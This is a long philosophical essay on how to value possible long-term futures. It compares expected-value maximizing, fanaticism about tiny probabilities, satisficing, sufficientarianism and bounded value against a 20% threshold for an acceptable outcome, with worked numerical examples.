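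In their world-government case, the two parts pull in opposite directions. The government would end a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone with bioweapons, but it would make all future civilization 5% less valuable, partly by reducing cultural and moral diversity. Let the future without this government be worth 1 if humanity survives. Then P_b = 0.99, Pₓ = 1, K_b = 1 and Kₓ = 0.95, so the government's overall impact is

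(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The government removes a 1% extinction risk but loses 5% of the future's value, so expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Maxipok counts only the 0.01 gain from removing the risk, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe. A maximizer would support the government only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%, or if the harm was unlikely to last. With the original 1% risk, the chance that people soon reformed the government and recovered the full 5% would have to be above 80%.

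Applying a 20% threshold to this case gives erratic results. If the surviving future would achieve 30% of possible value, the government lowers that to 28.5%, which is still above the threshold, so the chance of success rises from 99% to 100%. If the surviving future would achieve 21%, the government lowers that to 19.95%, and the chance of success drops from 99% to zero. In both cases the future loses a twentieth of its value, and someone maximizing expected value would oppose the government.

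### Survival and flourishing

Forethought's earlier example assumes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of its potential. Guaranteeing survival would add 2 points of expected value, while achieving the surviving future's full potential would add 72. Few people expect to do either, so William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, who developed this model for Forethought, also compare small steps. Raising the chance of survival by one point adds 0.1 points of expected value (1 × 10%), and raising the value of the surviving future by one point adds 0.8 (1 × 80%). Improving that future from 10% to 15% would therefore add 4 points, twice as much as eliminating every risk to survival, even though a 15% future would fall below a 20% threshold even if it were guaranteed.

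The comparison depends heavily on the starting figures. With a 65% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 50%, removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing does 1.9 times as much good as removing 1% of the risk to survival. With a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 1%, the ratio is 9,801. MacAskill and Trammell favor a ratio of around 100.

They also guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, this would leave flourishing about 100 times as important to work on. They conclude only that it has at least comparable priority, which is sensible given how rough the guesses are. Most people already want to survive, but hardly anyone campaigns for a better use of distant galaxies, and it may be hard to persuade people to do so.

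### Thresholds as rules of thumb

Nobody can calculate the expected value of the entire future before every decision, so people who want to maximize it need shortcuts. If thresholds are only shortcuts, as Fin Moorhouse suggested in the 2026 discussion of Forethought's essays, people should ignore a threshold whenever they have good evidence that following it would lead to a worse choice.

MacAskill and Assadi use a cutoff in this way. They suggest that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The world government would qualify, since it changes expected value by about 4%. Their cutoff applies to how much a decision matters, so it helps people choose what to work on without dividing futures into successes and failures. A problem that falls just below the cutoff,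 at 0.09%, is still worth solving if the solution takes few resources.

Moorhouse was answering a reader who doubted that people should aim for an ideal future at all, given that Forethought itself expects them to miss it. The reader compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and thought it might be wiser to improve the ship than to head for one small island. The reader also mentioned *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the political philosopher Gerald Gaus describes the difficult choice people sometimes face when the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

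Suppose a reform would guarantee a future with 12% of possible value but rule out anything better. Refusing it keeps open a path to a 90% future, but if that path fails, the result is 3%. If *p* is the chance that the path succeeds, a maximizer should refuse the reform when

90*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 12

which is true when *p* is above about 10.3%. Someone who wants only to pass a 20% threshold should refuse it however small *p* is, because the reform can never reach 20%. Maximizing is the more moderate policy here, but it depends on an estimate of *p*, and people know much less about distant, unfamiliar societies than about small changes to their own. Moorhouse hopes that the choice won't come up often, because many of the same steps, such as avoiding concentrated power, seem good both for reaching great futures and for improving ordinary ones.

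### Tiny chances of enormous futures

A maximizer's choices become much stranger when the probabilities are tiny. *Good v. Optimal Futures*, an essay on long-term priorities, calculates that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future full of simulated minds has a higher expected value than a guaranteed galaxy full of biological humans, because the simulated minds could be vastly more numerous. Preferring a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a certain, very good outcome is called fanaticism.

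*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives a starker case. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one person from malaria for certain, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Even if her chance of making the difference is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value. For any probability above zero, a large enough finite number of lives would give the same result.

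People can reach this conclusion through a series of choices that each look reasonable. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket that promised 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

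The accessible universe is too small for this version of the trick. If value is proportional to the number of star systems that people use well, a civilization can increase it tenfold only 22 times between one star system and all 10²². On the devil's terms, it would end up with a 97.8% chance of using them all well. But a maximizer would also accept much worse terms, such as halving the probability with each tenfold increase. Each swap would still multiply expected value by five. After 22 swaps, the civilization would have given up a certain, happy life around one star for about a one in 4.2 million chance of filling all the others, and it would otherwise go extinct. The universe also limits the possible value only if current physics is right, so a maximizer has to consider the small chance that the total is much larger, or infinite.

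### The price of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity. Under a reckless ranking, for any certain payoff and any tiny probability, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the certain payoff if its finite prize is large enough. Under a timid ranking, in some cases no increase in the prize makes up for a very slight drop in its probability. Under a non-transitive ranking, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A ranking can't avoid all three because, if a bigger prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, a chain of improvements leads from certainty to any tiny probability, and transitivity then makes the last gamble better than the first.

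Timidity is hard to defend, even though it looks like the natural choice. A timid person might say that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 people if a raffle ticket wins, which has a 10% chance. Engineers then redesign it to save 10,000 if the ticket wins, but with a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving only 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each further redesign multiplies the number saved by ten and reduces the number saved in a malfunction by one. After 1,000 redesigns, a malfunction saves nobody, and the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. If every redesign was an improvement, the timid person's judgment was wrong.

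Some philosophers propose ignoring any outcome whose probability is below a cutoff. But every outcome is extremely unlikely if we describe it in enough detail, so this rule could ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas consider a repaired version that gives almost no weight to the extreme ends of the range of outcomes and leaves the rest alone. On this version, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the cutoff is no better than a slightly larger chance, just above the cutoff, of creating a single life. The objection to a 20% line between good and bad futures applies here too, since an imperceptible difference determines the verdict. The view that value has an upper limit also avoids recklessness, but it has its own problems.

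Wilkinson's most original arguments rely on uncertainty about things nobody can change. Suppose a safe option adds a modest value *v* for certain, and a risky one has a tiny chance ε of adding something enormous. Someone who rejects fanaticism must say that, in some such case, the risky option is no better. But the total value of the world also includes what happened in ancient Egypt, which she doesn't know exactly. The safe option raises the total to a given level only if everything else falls short of that level by no more than *v*. The risky option has probability ε of doing so if everything else falls short by no more than the size of the prize. If her uncertainty about everything else is spread widely enough, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some. It would be very odd to deny that such an option is better. Her choice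 therefore depends on her uncertainty about ancient Egypt, although she can't affect what happened there.

Wilkinson then supposes that her uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of research would resolve it. She knows in advance that, whatever she learns, she will conclude that the risky option is no better than the safe one. Yet until she does the research, she has to say the risky option is better. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. Counting only the difference one's own choice makes, instead of the total value of the world, would avoid the problem, but that approach also has critics.

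Recklessness also conflicts with principles that seem obvious. Beckstead and Thomas start from any prize and use recklessness to find a larger one such that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain. They then find a third such that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on forever. A gamble that offers a half chance of the second prize, a quarter chance of the third, an eighth chance of the fourth, and so on is better than every prize it could pay out, so whatever a player won, they would want to give it back for another turn. Reckless people also have to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good.

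Both sides have serious problems, so the strangeness of fanatical choices isn't enough to refute maximizing expected value. Wilkinson adds that human intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% risk is negligible, but a weaker reason to distrust intuitions about chances of one in 10¹⁰⁰, where no method of estimating probabilities has a track record either.

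A traditional argument for maximizing expected value is that it pays off over many gambles. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make decisions that affect how well the world goes, so their gambles can average out even if one person's don't. This reply works for charities that run thousands of separate projects, but less well for the cosmic endowment, because everyone on Earth shares one future and can lose it only once. Gambles with the endowment would have to average out across civilizations elsewhere in the universe.

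*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, rejects the demand for a consistent theory. It argues that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. Humans managed without it for most of their history. But anyone deciding about the long-term future faces huge values from the start, and would need some other way to decide when a long shot is worth taking. Moorhouse suggests the less drastic response of accepting that a plan has the highest expected value but denying that it is the right plan.

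### Does the far future depend on long shots?

Fanaticism matters more if it arises outside thought experiments. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether ordinary efforts to improve the far future also rely on tiny probabilities. The far future could be enormous, but it is very hard to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell toward chance within about five years. If people's influence on the world fades in a similar way, they may be unable to affect the distant future on purpose.

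Tarsney builds two models to test this. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, it spreads through space in every direction, so the resources it can use grow with the cube of time. Even that growth can be too slow to offset the loss of an action's influence over time. If half of the influence disappears every century, cubic growth multiplies the resources by a million between year 100 and year 10,000, but by then only about one part in 10³⁰ of the original influence remains.

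A small chance that the influence never fades can change the result, because the value would then be so large. Tarsney concludes that the argument for focusing on the far future looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value and are willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical value. But on some plausible views about the world, the argument depends heavily on those probabilities, and someone who rejects such fanaticism might do better to focus on the near future.

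MacAskill and Assadi think that lasting influence is much more likely than this suggests. An advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check that their goals haven't changed. They think some values or institutions are reasonably likely to become permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction.

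That would make permanent influence a realistic possibility for humanity, but any one person's chance of changing the outcome could still be tiny. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a permanent constitution takes effect, and a donor has a one-in-100-million chance of improving it. Her overall chance of success is two in a billion. Still, her position differs from the positronium donor's, because ten million people with independent chances like hers would together have about a 2% chance of success. Few people would call it fanatical to support an effort with those odds.

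### Mistaken estimates

Even with ordinary probabilities, a maximizer can systematically misjudge how much good she does. MacAskill and Trammell give an example that weakens the usual argument for preventing catastrophes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run, and nobody knows which. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and would achieve 19% of possible value if it survived. A badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve only 1% if it survived. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%, so preventing a catastrophe appears to save a future worth 10% of possible value.

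But a catastrophe that somebody prevents was probably going to happen in the badly run world. The probability is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%, so the expected value of the future they save is

95% × 1% + 5% × 19% = 1.9%

and the simple estimate was about five times too high. The correlation could also run the other way. If computers can get much more out of each calculation than people now think, AI might become dangerous sooner, but the future people saved from it could also be more valuable. MacAskill and Trammell find the first argument stronger, though they admit this is debatable.

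Choosing the option with the highest estimate also tends to make people expect too much from it. Suppose ten plans would each achieve 10% of possible value, but the estimates are off by random, independent amounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to achieve almost 18%. It will actually achieve 10%, and the average gap grows with the number of plans compared.

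A maximizer can reply that these are reasons to make better estimates. She should lower the highest ones toward the average, particularly when the evidence is weak, and ask what kind of world she would be in if her plan worked. A threshold wouldn't spare her this work, because she would need the same estimates to know which plans were likely to pass it. In the example with ten plans, someone looking for a 15% future would usually think she had found one.

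### Maximizing the wrong thing

Better estimates don't help if they are estimates of the wrong quantity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes this argument in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Maximizing something means giving up everything else whenever the two conflict, which Karnofsky considers a terrible idea unless one is really sure it's the right thing to maximize. Effective altruists can't define or measure the good they want to maximize, and they disagree about what it is. For example, some think the long-term future is better the more people it contains, while others think nearly the opposite.

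Karnofsky would expect a bitterly divided community if all of them pursued their own best guess without restraint. *Good v. Optimal Futures* describes the same danger. A universe full of simulated minds may be the best possible future to someone who thinks such minds matter, and a complete waste to someone who thinks they don't. Anything that makes one ideal more likely can make the other less likely, so two altruists who agree on nearly everything could spend their lives undoing each other's work. They would have less reason to fight if both focused on preventing extinction, because extinction would ruin both ideals.

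Karnofsky also worries about honesty and promises. It is often unclear whether a lie that raises money for a good charity would increase total welfare. If even 20% of a community decided that it would, the community would be unusually dishonest, and the other 80% might start to behave worse too.

An obvious reply is that these people would be maximizing badly, because trust is useful for almost any goal and a competent maximizer would therefore keep her promises, tell the truth and be a good friend. Karnofsky agrees that dishonesty and division would probably be bad for most of the goals effective altruists have. But he doubts that this argument would restrain everybody, and he points out that spreading a goal can be bad for the goal. Even if a perfect maximizer would never lie for money, telling thousands of imperfect people to maximize could still produce more liars. In 2022 he thought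 the movement mostly avoided these problems because its members were moderate people with ordinary values. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's major donors, collapsed that year, he said he would now write that part less reassuringly.

One commenter thought Karnofsky had the pressures backwards, and expected effective altruists to become too moderate and forget why maximizing matters. The commenter's reasons were that people want their friends to like them, most grew up with common-sense morality, and a growing movement tries not to look strange.

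The commenter also argued that uncertainty about morality strongly favors moderation, and a maximizer can reach the same conclusion by calculation. Suppose she is 60% confident in one moral theory and 40% confident in another, and uses those weights to average the shares of possible value they assign. A plan that achieves 100% by the first theory and nothing by the second has an expected share of 60%. A compromise that achieves 90% by both has an expected share of 90%, so she should choose it. But the calculation includes only the theories she has thought of, and Karnofsky worries most about the harm that maximizers do to things whose importance they haven't seen.

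## Stopping at good enough

Someone who distrusts maximizing can instead take the first good enough option she finds. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and proposed it as a model of how people choose when they lack the time and information to find the best option. Some philosophers later extended the idea to morality, arguing that people may settle for a good enough outcome even when they could easily bring about a better one. A related view, sufficientarianism, holds that what matters most is that each person has enough.

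### Aspiration levels

The standard economic model describes a person who knows all the options, can work out what each would lead to, and ranks the results consistently. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people make these calculations in complicated situations. He suggested a simpler procedure, in which a person gives each possible outcome a payoff of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. He tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Eight more moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

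An outcome has a payoff of 1 if it meets the person's aspiration level and 0 if it doesn't. In Simon's example, someone selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both have a payoff of 1. One objection is that $25,000 is still better. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller may never get to choose between those two. A payoff of 0 or 1 can also be a fair approximation if extra money is worth less and less to her. Neither answer implies that she should be indifferent between the two offers if she has both at once.

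When waiting is costly, accepting a good enough offer can even be the best policy. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $200. If the seller has an offer of *r* dollars that she can keep, one more offer will improve on it by an average of

(20,000 − *r*)² ÷ 20,000

This equals $200 when *r* is $18,000, so she should take the first offer of at least that much. If waiting costs $800, she should take the first offer of at least $16,000.

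Simon (1978) said in his Nobel lecture that he had shown this kind of equivalence in the 1950s, also with a house sale. But he didn't want satisficing to depend on it, because a seller who can estimate the costs and benefits of waiting hardly needs a simpler method. In his account, people set their aspirations by experience, aiming higher where good options are common and lower where they are rare.

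Yudkowsky's explanation of his 20% fits this description closely, since he set the level by how bad humanity's prospects look to him.

Simon also pointed out that people can satisfice by finding either the best option in a simplified world or a good enough option in a more realistic one. A maximizer who describes the entire future with two numbers, the chance of survival and the average value of surviving, is doing the first. She is also settling for an approximation, and not obviously a better one. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing is typically worse than optimizing when people know the probabilities, but can be highly effective when they don't. This is encouraging for satisficers, since nobody knows the probabilities for the far future. But nobody has seen how spacefaring civilizations turn out,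 so there is little to base an aspiration level on.

### Choosing less when more costs nothing

The moral version of satisficing comes mainly from the philosopher Michael Slote. The philosopher John Turri defines satisficing consequentialism as the view that an act is right if it promotes a good enough outcome. Its main attraction is that it demands less than maximizing. A person who always had to do the most good would have to give away most of what she owns, and many people think morality can't require that.

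Two of Slote's examples show how far he takes the idea. In one, a hotel manager finds a stranded family late at night and gives them the first cabin that suits them, without checking whether a nicer one is free. In the other, someone who has had a good lunch turns down a free snack that she would have enjoyed. The manager saves herself some work, but Slote thinks the second person can reasonably refuse the snack just because she is fine as she is, even though refusing saves her nothing.

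Philip Pettit, who debated Slote in 1984, accepted that people can have good reasons to settle for less, such as the trouble of comparing options. But he objected to settling for less when someone knows both options and the better one is no harder to get, because they then have a reason to choose the better option and no reason to choose the other.

Whether "good enough" is plausible also depends on how one measures it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes an absolute version, which requires an outcome to reach a certain level, from a comparative version, which requires it only to come reasonably close to the best available. He finds the absolute version attractive if value is subjective, as pleasure is, and rejects the comparative one. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), he uses the lunch example to support the absolute version. He also warns that a principle can suit one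 set of values and not another. Someone who cares most about scientific discovery may think that further discoveries never stop mattering, however many have been made.

Hurka's distinction counts against defending a percentage threshold by appealing to contented people who refuse snacks, because a threshold share is comparative, while those people are content with an absolute level of well-being. Suppose a drug can remove all of a patient's pain, or a fifth of it for the same price. A doctor who chooses the smaller dose achieves 20% of what was possible but leaves the patient in agony. The absolute version would instead support the LessWrong reader who was content with 0.00002% of possible value, since everyone in that future lives well.

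The philosopher Ben Bradley raised the best-known objection, which is that satisficing permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose civilization is on course for 90% of possible value, and an official can press a button that lowers this to 25%. Pressing it saves no effort and benefits nobody. If every outcome above 20% is good enough, she does nothing wrong by pressing it, even if this wastes the equivalent of 13 billion galaxies. Raising the threshold to 85% would rule this out, but she could still waste 5% of possible value for no reason. Morality would also become almost as demanding as it is for a maximizer.

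A defender could say that people may leave a future at 25% but mustn't lower a better one to that level. This reply relies on a moral difference between causing a loss and allowing one, which consequentialists usually reject. It also doesn't help if the official has to choose between a button that leads to 25% and one that leads to 90%, because then neither result is the default.

A more promising reply limits the effort that morality can demand, but requires people to do as much good as they can with whatever effort they make. The official then has to choose the 90% future, because pressing that button is no harder. But this version is oddly strict with people who do more than they have to. Suppose the limit is ten hours of charity work a week. A volunteer who works thirty hours but achieves slightly less than she could have in that time acts wrongly, while one who works ten hours efficiently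 does not, even though she does far less good.

Even so, the effort version keeps the most defensible part of satisficing, which is that people may settle for less if they have a reason. Yudkowsky has one, because turning down a 20% future to look for a better one could mean losing both. Nothing in his reply suggests he would be indifferent between 20% and 90% if he could simply pick.

### Enough for each person

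In the 1980s the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality has no moral importance in itself, and that what matters is whether everyone has enough. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, with only forty units available. If they share equally, each gets four and they all die, but if eight people get five each, those eight survive.

Paula Casal splits the sufficiency view into two theses (summarized in Farrelly 2007, *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*). The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that once they do, certain further requirements, such as equality or giving priority to the worse off, don't apply. Liam Shields proposed replacing the negative thesis with a weaker one, the shift thesis, on which our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough but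 don't disappear. Timmer (2021) lists the shift thesis among the claims that define sufficientarianism.

Roger Crisp gives an argument for having a threshold at all. Suppose we give more weight to helping people the worse off they are. On a welfare scale from 1 to about 100, the first point a person gains might have a weight of 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1. We can either raise ten people from 1 to 51, relieving terrible suffering, or give 15,000 people a chocolate that raises each from 98 to 99. The ten people's gains have a total weight of 37,750. Each chocolate has a weight of 3, for a total of 45,000, so this weighting favors giving out the chocolates.

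In a future with 10³² people, small treats for the fortunate could outweigh almost any amount of suffering in this way. To avoid this, Crisp gives absolute priority to helping people below the line, unless the benefits are trivial. Among those people, helping matters more when they are worse off, when more of them benefit, and when each benefits more. Nobody above the line gets priority. Crisp finds this intuitive because he sees no reason to give fine wine to people at level 80 rather than level 90. An impartial spectator would feel compassion for people who lack something important, and neither group does.

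### Where the line falls

If the line is at basic needs, the gap between billionaires and people who can barely feed themselves is morally irrelevant under the negative thesis. If the line is much higher, people below it who live comfortably have the same absolute priority for help over those above it as people in serious need do.

Crisp considers how much well-being should count as enough if the universe contains trillions of beings who live far better than anyone on Earth. His intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough. Someone who could have lived for a million years might disagree. But if the amount required rose with what was possible, "enough" would be a relative standard, like a share of possible value.

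Some critics doubt that any threshold matters as much as sufficientarians claim. Shlomi Segall's *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2014) argues that no fundamental value explains why benefiting people below a particular threshold would improve an outcome in a special way. This is close to the objection that nothing changes at 20% of possible value. Sufficientarians can answer it better than defenders of a percentage can, because hunger, pain and early death end or ease as a person's life improves, but they still have to explain why the last small step to the threshold matters so much.

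Another objection is that the view neglects what happens above the line. As *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* explains, Frankfurt attributed the harms that people blame on inequality to some people having too little in absolute terms. Casal replied that this doesn't show that the distribution of additional resources is irrelevant once everyone has enough. If two comfortable settlements discovered a thousand unclaimed star systems and one took them all, the negative thesis would give no reason to object. Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them, and the shift thesis is one way to accept this.

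Absolute priority also has extreme results near the line. In Crisp's example, the line is at 25, and we can either raise one person from 22 to 24 or raise any number of people from 26 to 100. His principle favors the one person. He thinks this is less implausible than it looks, because compassion applies only to the person below the line. The result is harder to accept if it denies splendid lives to a million people at 26. Minimizing the number of people below the line would be worse in another way, since it would favor raising someone from 24 to 25 over raising someone else from 1 to 20.

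Priority for people below the line could also use up all of a society's spare resources. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) points out that there will always be rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent. If helping their victims always comes before small benefits for everyone else, a society has to keep spending on harder and harder cases, and nobody lives above the minimum. A spacefaring civilization would be rich but would also have far more hard cases. If one person in a billion had an incurable condition, a population of 10³² would include 10²³ such people.

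### Two futures compared

Sufficiency and a threshold share can lead to opposite judgments of the same future, because sufficiency depends on how well each person's life goes in absolute terms, while a threshold share depends on how the total value compares with the best possible. A large future that achieves 30% of possible value but includes a miserable minority could meet the threshold and fail on sufficiency. The reverse could be true of a small future in which everyone lives well but which achieves only a millionth of possible value.

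We can put numbers on them if we assume that value is proportional to the number of people living well, that a miserable life is as bad as a good life is good, and that the best achievable future has a hundred billion people around each of 10²² stars. In the large future, good lives add 31% of the best achievable future's value and miserable lives subtract 1%.

| | Large future | Small future |
|---|---|---|
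| Share of possible value | 30% | 0.0001% |
| People living well at any time | 3.1 × 10³² | 10²⁷ |
| People living in misery at any time | 10³¹ | None |
| Proportion of people living well | 97% | 100% |
| Passes a 20% threshold | Yes | No |
| Everyone has enough | No | Yes |

The large future is 300,000 times as valuable when value is summed in the usual way, but its miserable minority is ten thousand times the size of the small future's entire population. A 20% threshold doesn't account for this minority separately, because it applies only to the net total.

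Not all sufficientarians have to prefer the small future. In Frankfurt's example of scarcity, the natural aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, and the large future does far better on that count. The small future does better if the aim is to minimize the number or proportion of people below the line. The three aims coincide when the population is fixed, as with Frankfurt's ten people, but not when the choice also determines how many people will exist.

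Someone can also give misery extra weight without giving it absolute priority. If each miserable life counts ten times as much as a good one, the large future still scores 31 − 10, or 21 points. Its score falls to zero, below the small future's, when misery counts 31 times as much. If only one person in a billion were miserable, misery would have to count about a billion times as much for the score to reach zero. So the comparison depends heavily on how many people are miserable, which the phrase "a miserable minority" leaves open.

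My sympathies aside, most people who dislike the large future would presumably want to know whether the misery was avoidable.

If the civilization could help these people with a small part of its wealth, the obvious complaint is that it doesn't. The best response would then be to help them, not to give up all but a millionth of the galaxies.

### The second half of Yudkowsky's definition

Besides the 20% threshold, Yudkowsky requires that existing humans not suffer death or any other awful fate. This works like a sufficiency requirement because it applies to each person separately, it doesn't depend on what else was possible, and no amount of value elsewhere makes up for failing it. The bar is low, since a dull or lonely life isn't an awful fate. But he doesn't accept anything like the negative thesis, because a future in which everyone alive today does well can still fall short of 20%.

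The condition protects only the eight billion people alive today, who would make up about one in 4 × 10²² of the large future's population. If they all do well and the 10³¹ miserable people are all born later, the large future is okay by Yudkowsky's definition. It is hard to see why a person's misery should count against an outcome only if she was born before the AI was built. He may expect the 20% threshold to protect later generations, since misery lowers the total, but in the large future it lowers the total by only one point.

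Extending the condition to everyone who will ever live would make it too strict. Among 10³² people, somebody will almost certainly suffer an awful fate, so nearly every large future would fail. A limit on the proportion of miserable lives, such as one in a million, would be more practical. It would exclude the large future, where about 3% of lives are miserable, and allow a civilization that had done nearly everything it could. The exact limit would be as arbitrary as the 20%.

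### Future generations and additional people

Sufficiency is particularly useful for thinking about people who don't exist yet. Our choices affect which people will be born, so someone born into a ruined world often can't say that we made her worse off, because she would never have existed if we had acted differently. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser (2009) respond with a threshold conception of harm, in which we can harm a person by causing her to live below a certain level, even if she would otherwise not have existed. They argue that the threshold should be a sufficient level.

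This explains what is wrong with creating the miserable people in the large future, even if none of them would have existed without the policy that made them miserable. It gives the people in the small future no similar complaint, because they all have enough. The people who might have filled the other galaxies never exist, so leaving those galaxies empty puts nobody below the threshold.

On the total view in population ethics, the empty galaxies are a great loss. According to *Population Ethics*, this view holds that happy people are good and that having more of them makes an outcome better, other things being equal. A strict sufficientarian can deny it. If the only thing that matters about welfare is how far people fall short of enough, the badness of an outcome is

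total shortfall = sum of (*L* − *w*) over everyone whose welfare *w* is below the sufficient level *L*

A person above the line adds zero to this sum, so creating her makes the outcome no better. Once everyone has enough, there is no reason to create anyone else for their own sake, and some reason not to, because any new person might end up below the line.

The formula avoids one notorious result of the total view, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. But it has troubling results of its own. An empty universe has no shortfall, so it ties with the small future and beats the large one. If the sufficient level is 50, a trillion people at 49 have a total shortfall of a trillion, while a million people in torment at −50 have one of 100 million. The first outcome is therefore ten thousand times worse under the formula,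 although everyone in it is glad to be alive.

A strict sufficientarian need not welcome extinction. If eighty good years are enough, killing a healthy thirty-year-old takes fifty of them from her. But if everyone alive lived out a full, happy life and chose to have no children, there would be nothing to regret by this standard. Many people would disagree, either because they value happy lives that haven't started yet or because they want human projects to continue.

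Sufficientarians can avoid this conclusion by treating sufficiency as one concern among several. For instance, they could first make sure that people have enough, and then try to create as many good lives as possible. If the first concern has absolute priority, the problem of endless hard cases returns, and they may never get to the second. If it has only extra weight, additional good lives can eventually justify some people falling short, and sufficientarians have to decide how many additional lives that takes.

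## Value with an upper limit

Another way to weigh additional good lives is to say that they always make an outcome better, but by less and less, so that the total never passes a ceiling. This is bounded value. MacAskill and Assadi write its simplest version as

V = f(total wellbeing)

where total wellbeing is the sum over everyone who ever lives, and f is a function that always rises but never passes a fixed upper limit.

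Because f always rises, the formula ranks futures in the same order as the plain total does. The ceiling only changes how much better one future is than another, which affects each future's share of possible value and which gambles are worth taking.

### From a jump to a curve

A threshold is an extreme case of such a function. Let x be the share of the accessible star systems that a civilization uses well, and let

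V = xᵐ ÷ (xᵐ + 0.2ᵐ)

V is 50% when x is 20%, whatever the value of m. If m is 10, V rises from 37% at x = 19% to 62% at x = 21%. If m is 100, it rises from 0.6% to 99% over the same range. As m grows without limit, the curve approaches a jump from 0% to 100% at x = 20%.

A gentler curve has no jump, but it still has to flatten somewhere. A convenient example is

V = 1 − e^(−n/k)

where n is the number of star systems used well and k determines how quickly the curve flattens. While n is much smaller than k, value is nearly proportional to n. At n = k, a civilization has 63% of the ceiling, and at about 4.6 times k it has 99%. The table shows three choices of k, with each share measured against using all 10²² systems well.

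| k | Share from 0.00002% of the systems | Share from a fifth of the systems | Systems needed for a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 22 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 18% | Practically 100% | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10²² | 0.00003% | 29% | 1.35 × 10²¹ |

With the smallest k, the LessWrong reader's future is about as good as a future can be, and a civilization would pass Yudkowsky's 20% with a tiny part of the Milky Way. With the largest k, the reader's future is worth almost nothing. With the middle k, 10¹⁶, the reader's future just misses 20%, but lowering k to 8 × 10¹⁵ would raise it to 22%. So instead of deciding where to draw the line, we have to decide how large k is, and the plausible values span many orders of magnitude.

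The curve is still an improvement in one way, because a small change in k changes the values only slightly, and the curve never classes one future as a success and an almost identical one as a failure. Someone who is unsure about k can also average the shares across the three rows. With equal confidence in each row, the average is about 39% for the reader's future and about 76% for a fifth of the systems.

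### The case for a ceiling

The intuitive case for an upper limit on value comes from common-sense utopia. In MacAskill and Assadi's description, a hundred billion happy people choose among many groups and cultures, science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. It is hard to say what this world lacks. MacAskill and Assadi think that, by common-sense standards, it has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future, and few people would risk it for a 0.1% chance of something better.

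This intuition puts an upper bound on k. Suppose common-sense utopia uses one star system, and someone would refuse to exchange it for a 0.1% chance of all 10²² systems and a 99.9% chance of extinction. Under the formula above, the utopia must then be worth more than 0.1% of the ceiling, so k must be below about 1,000. A civilization would therefore have 99% of possible value by the time it had settled 4,600 star systems, and the rest of the Milky Way would add almost nothing.

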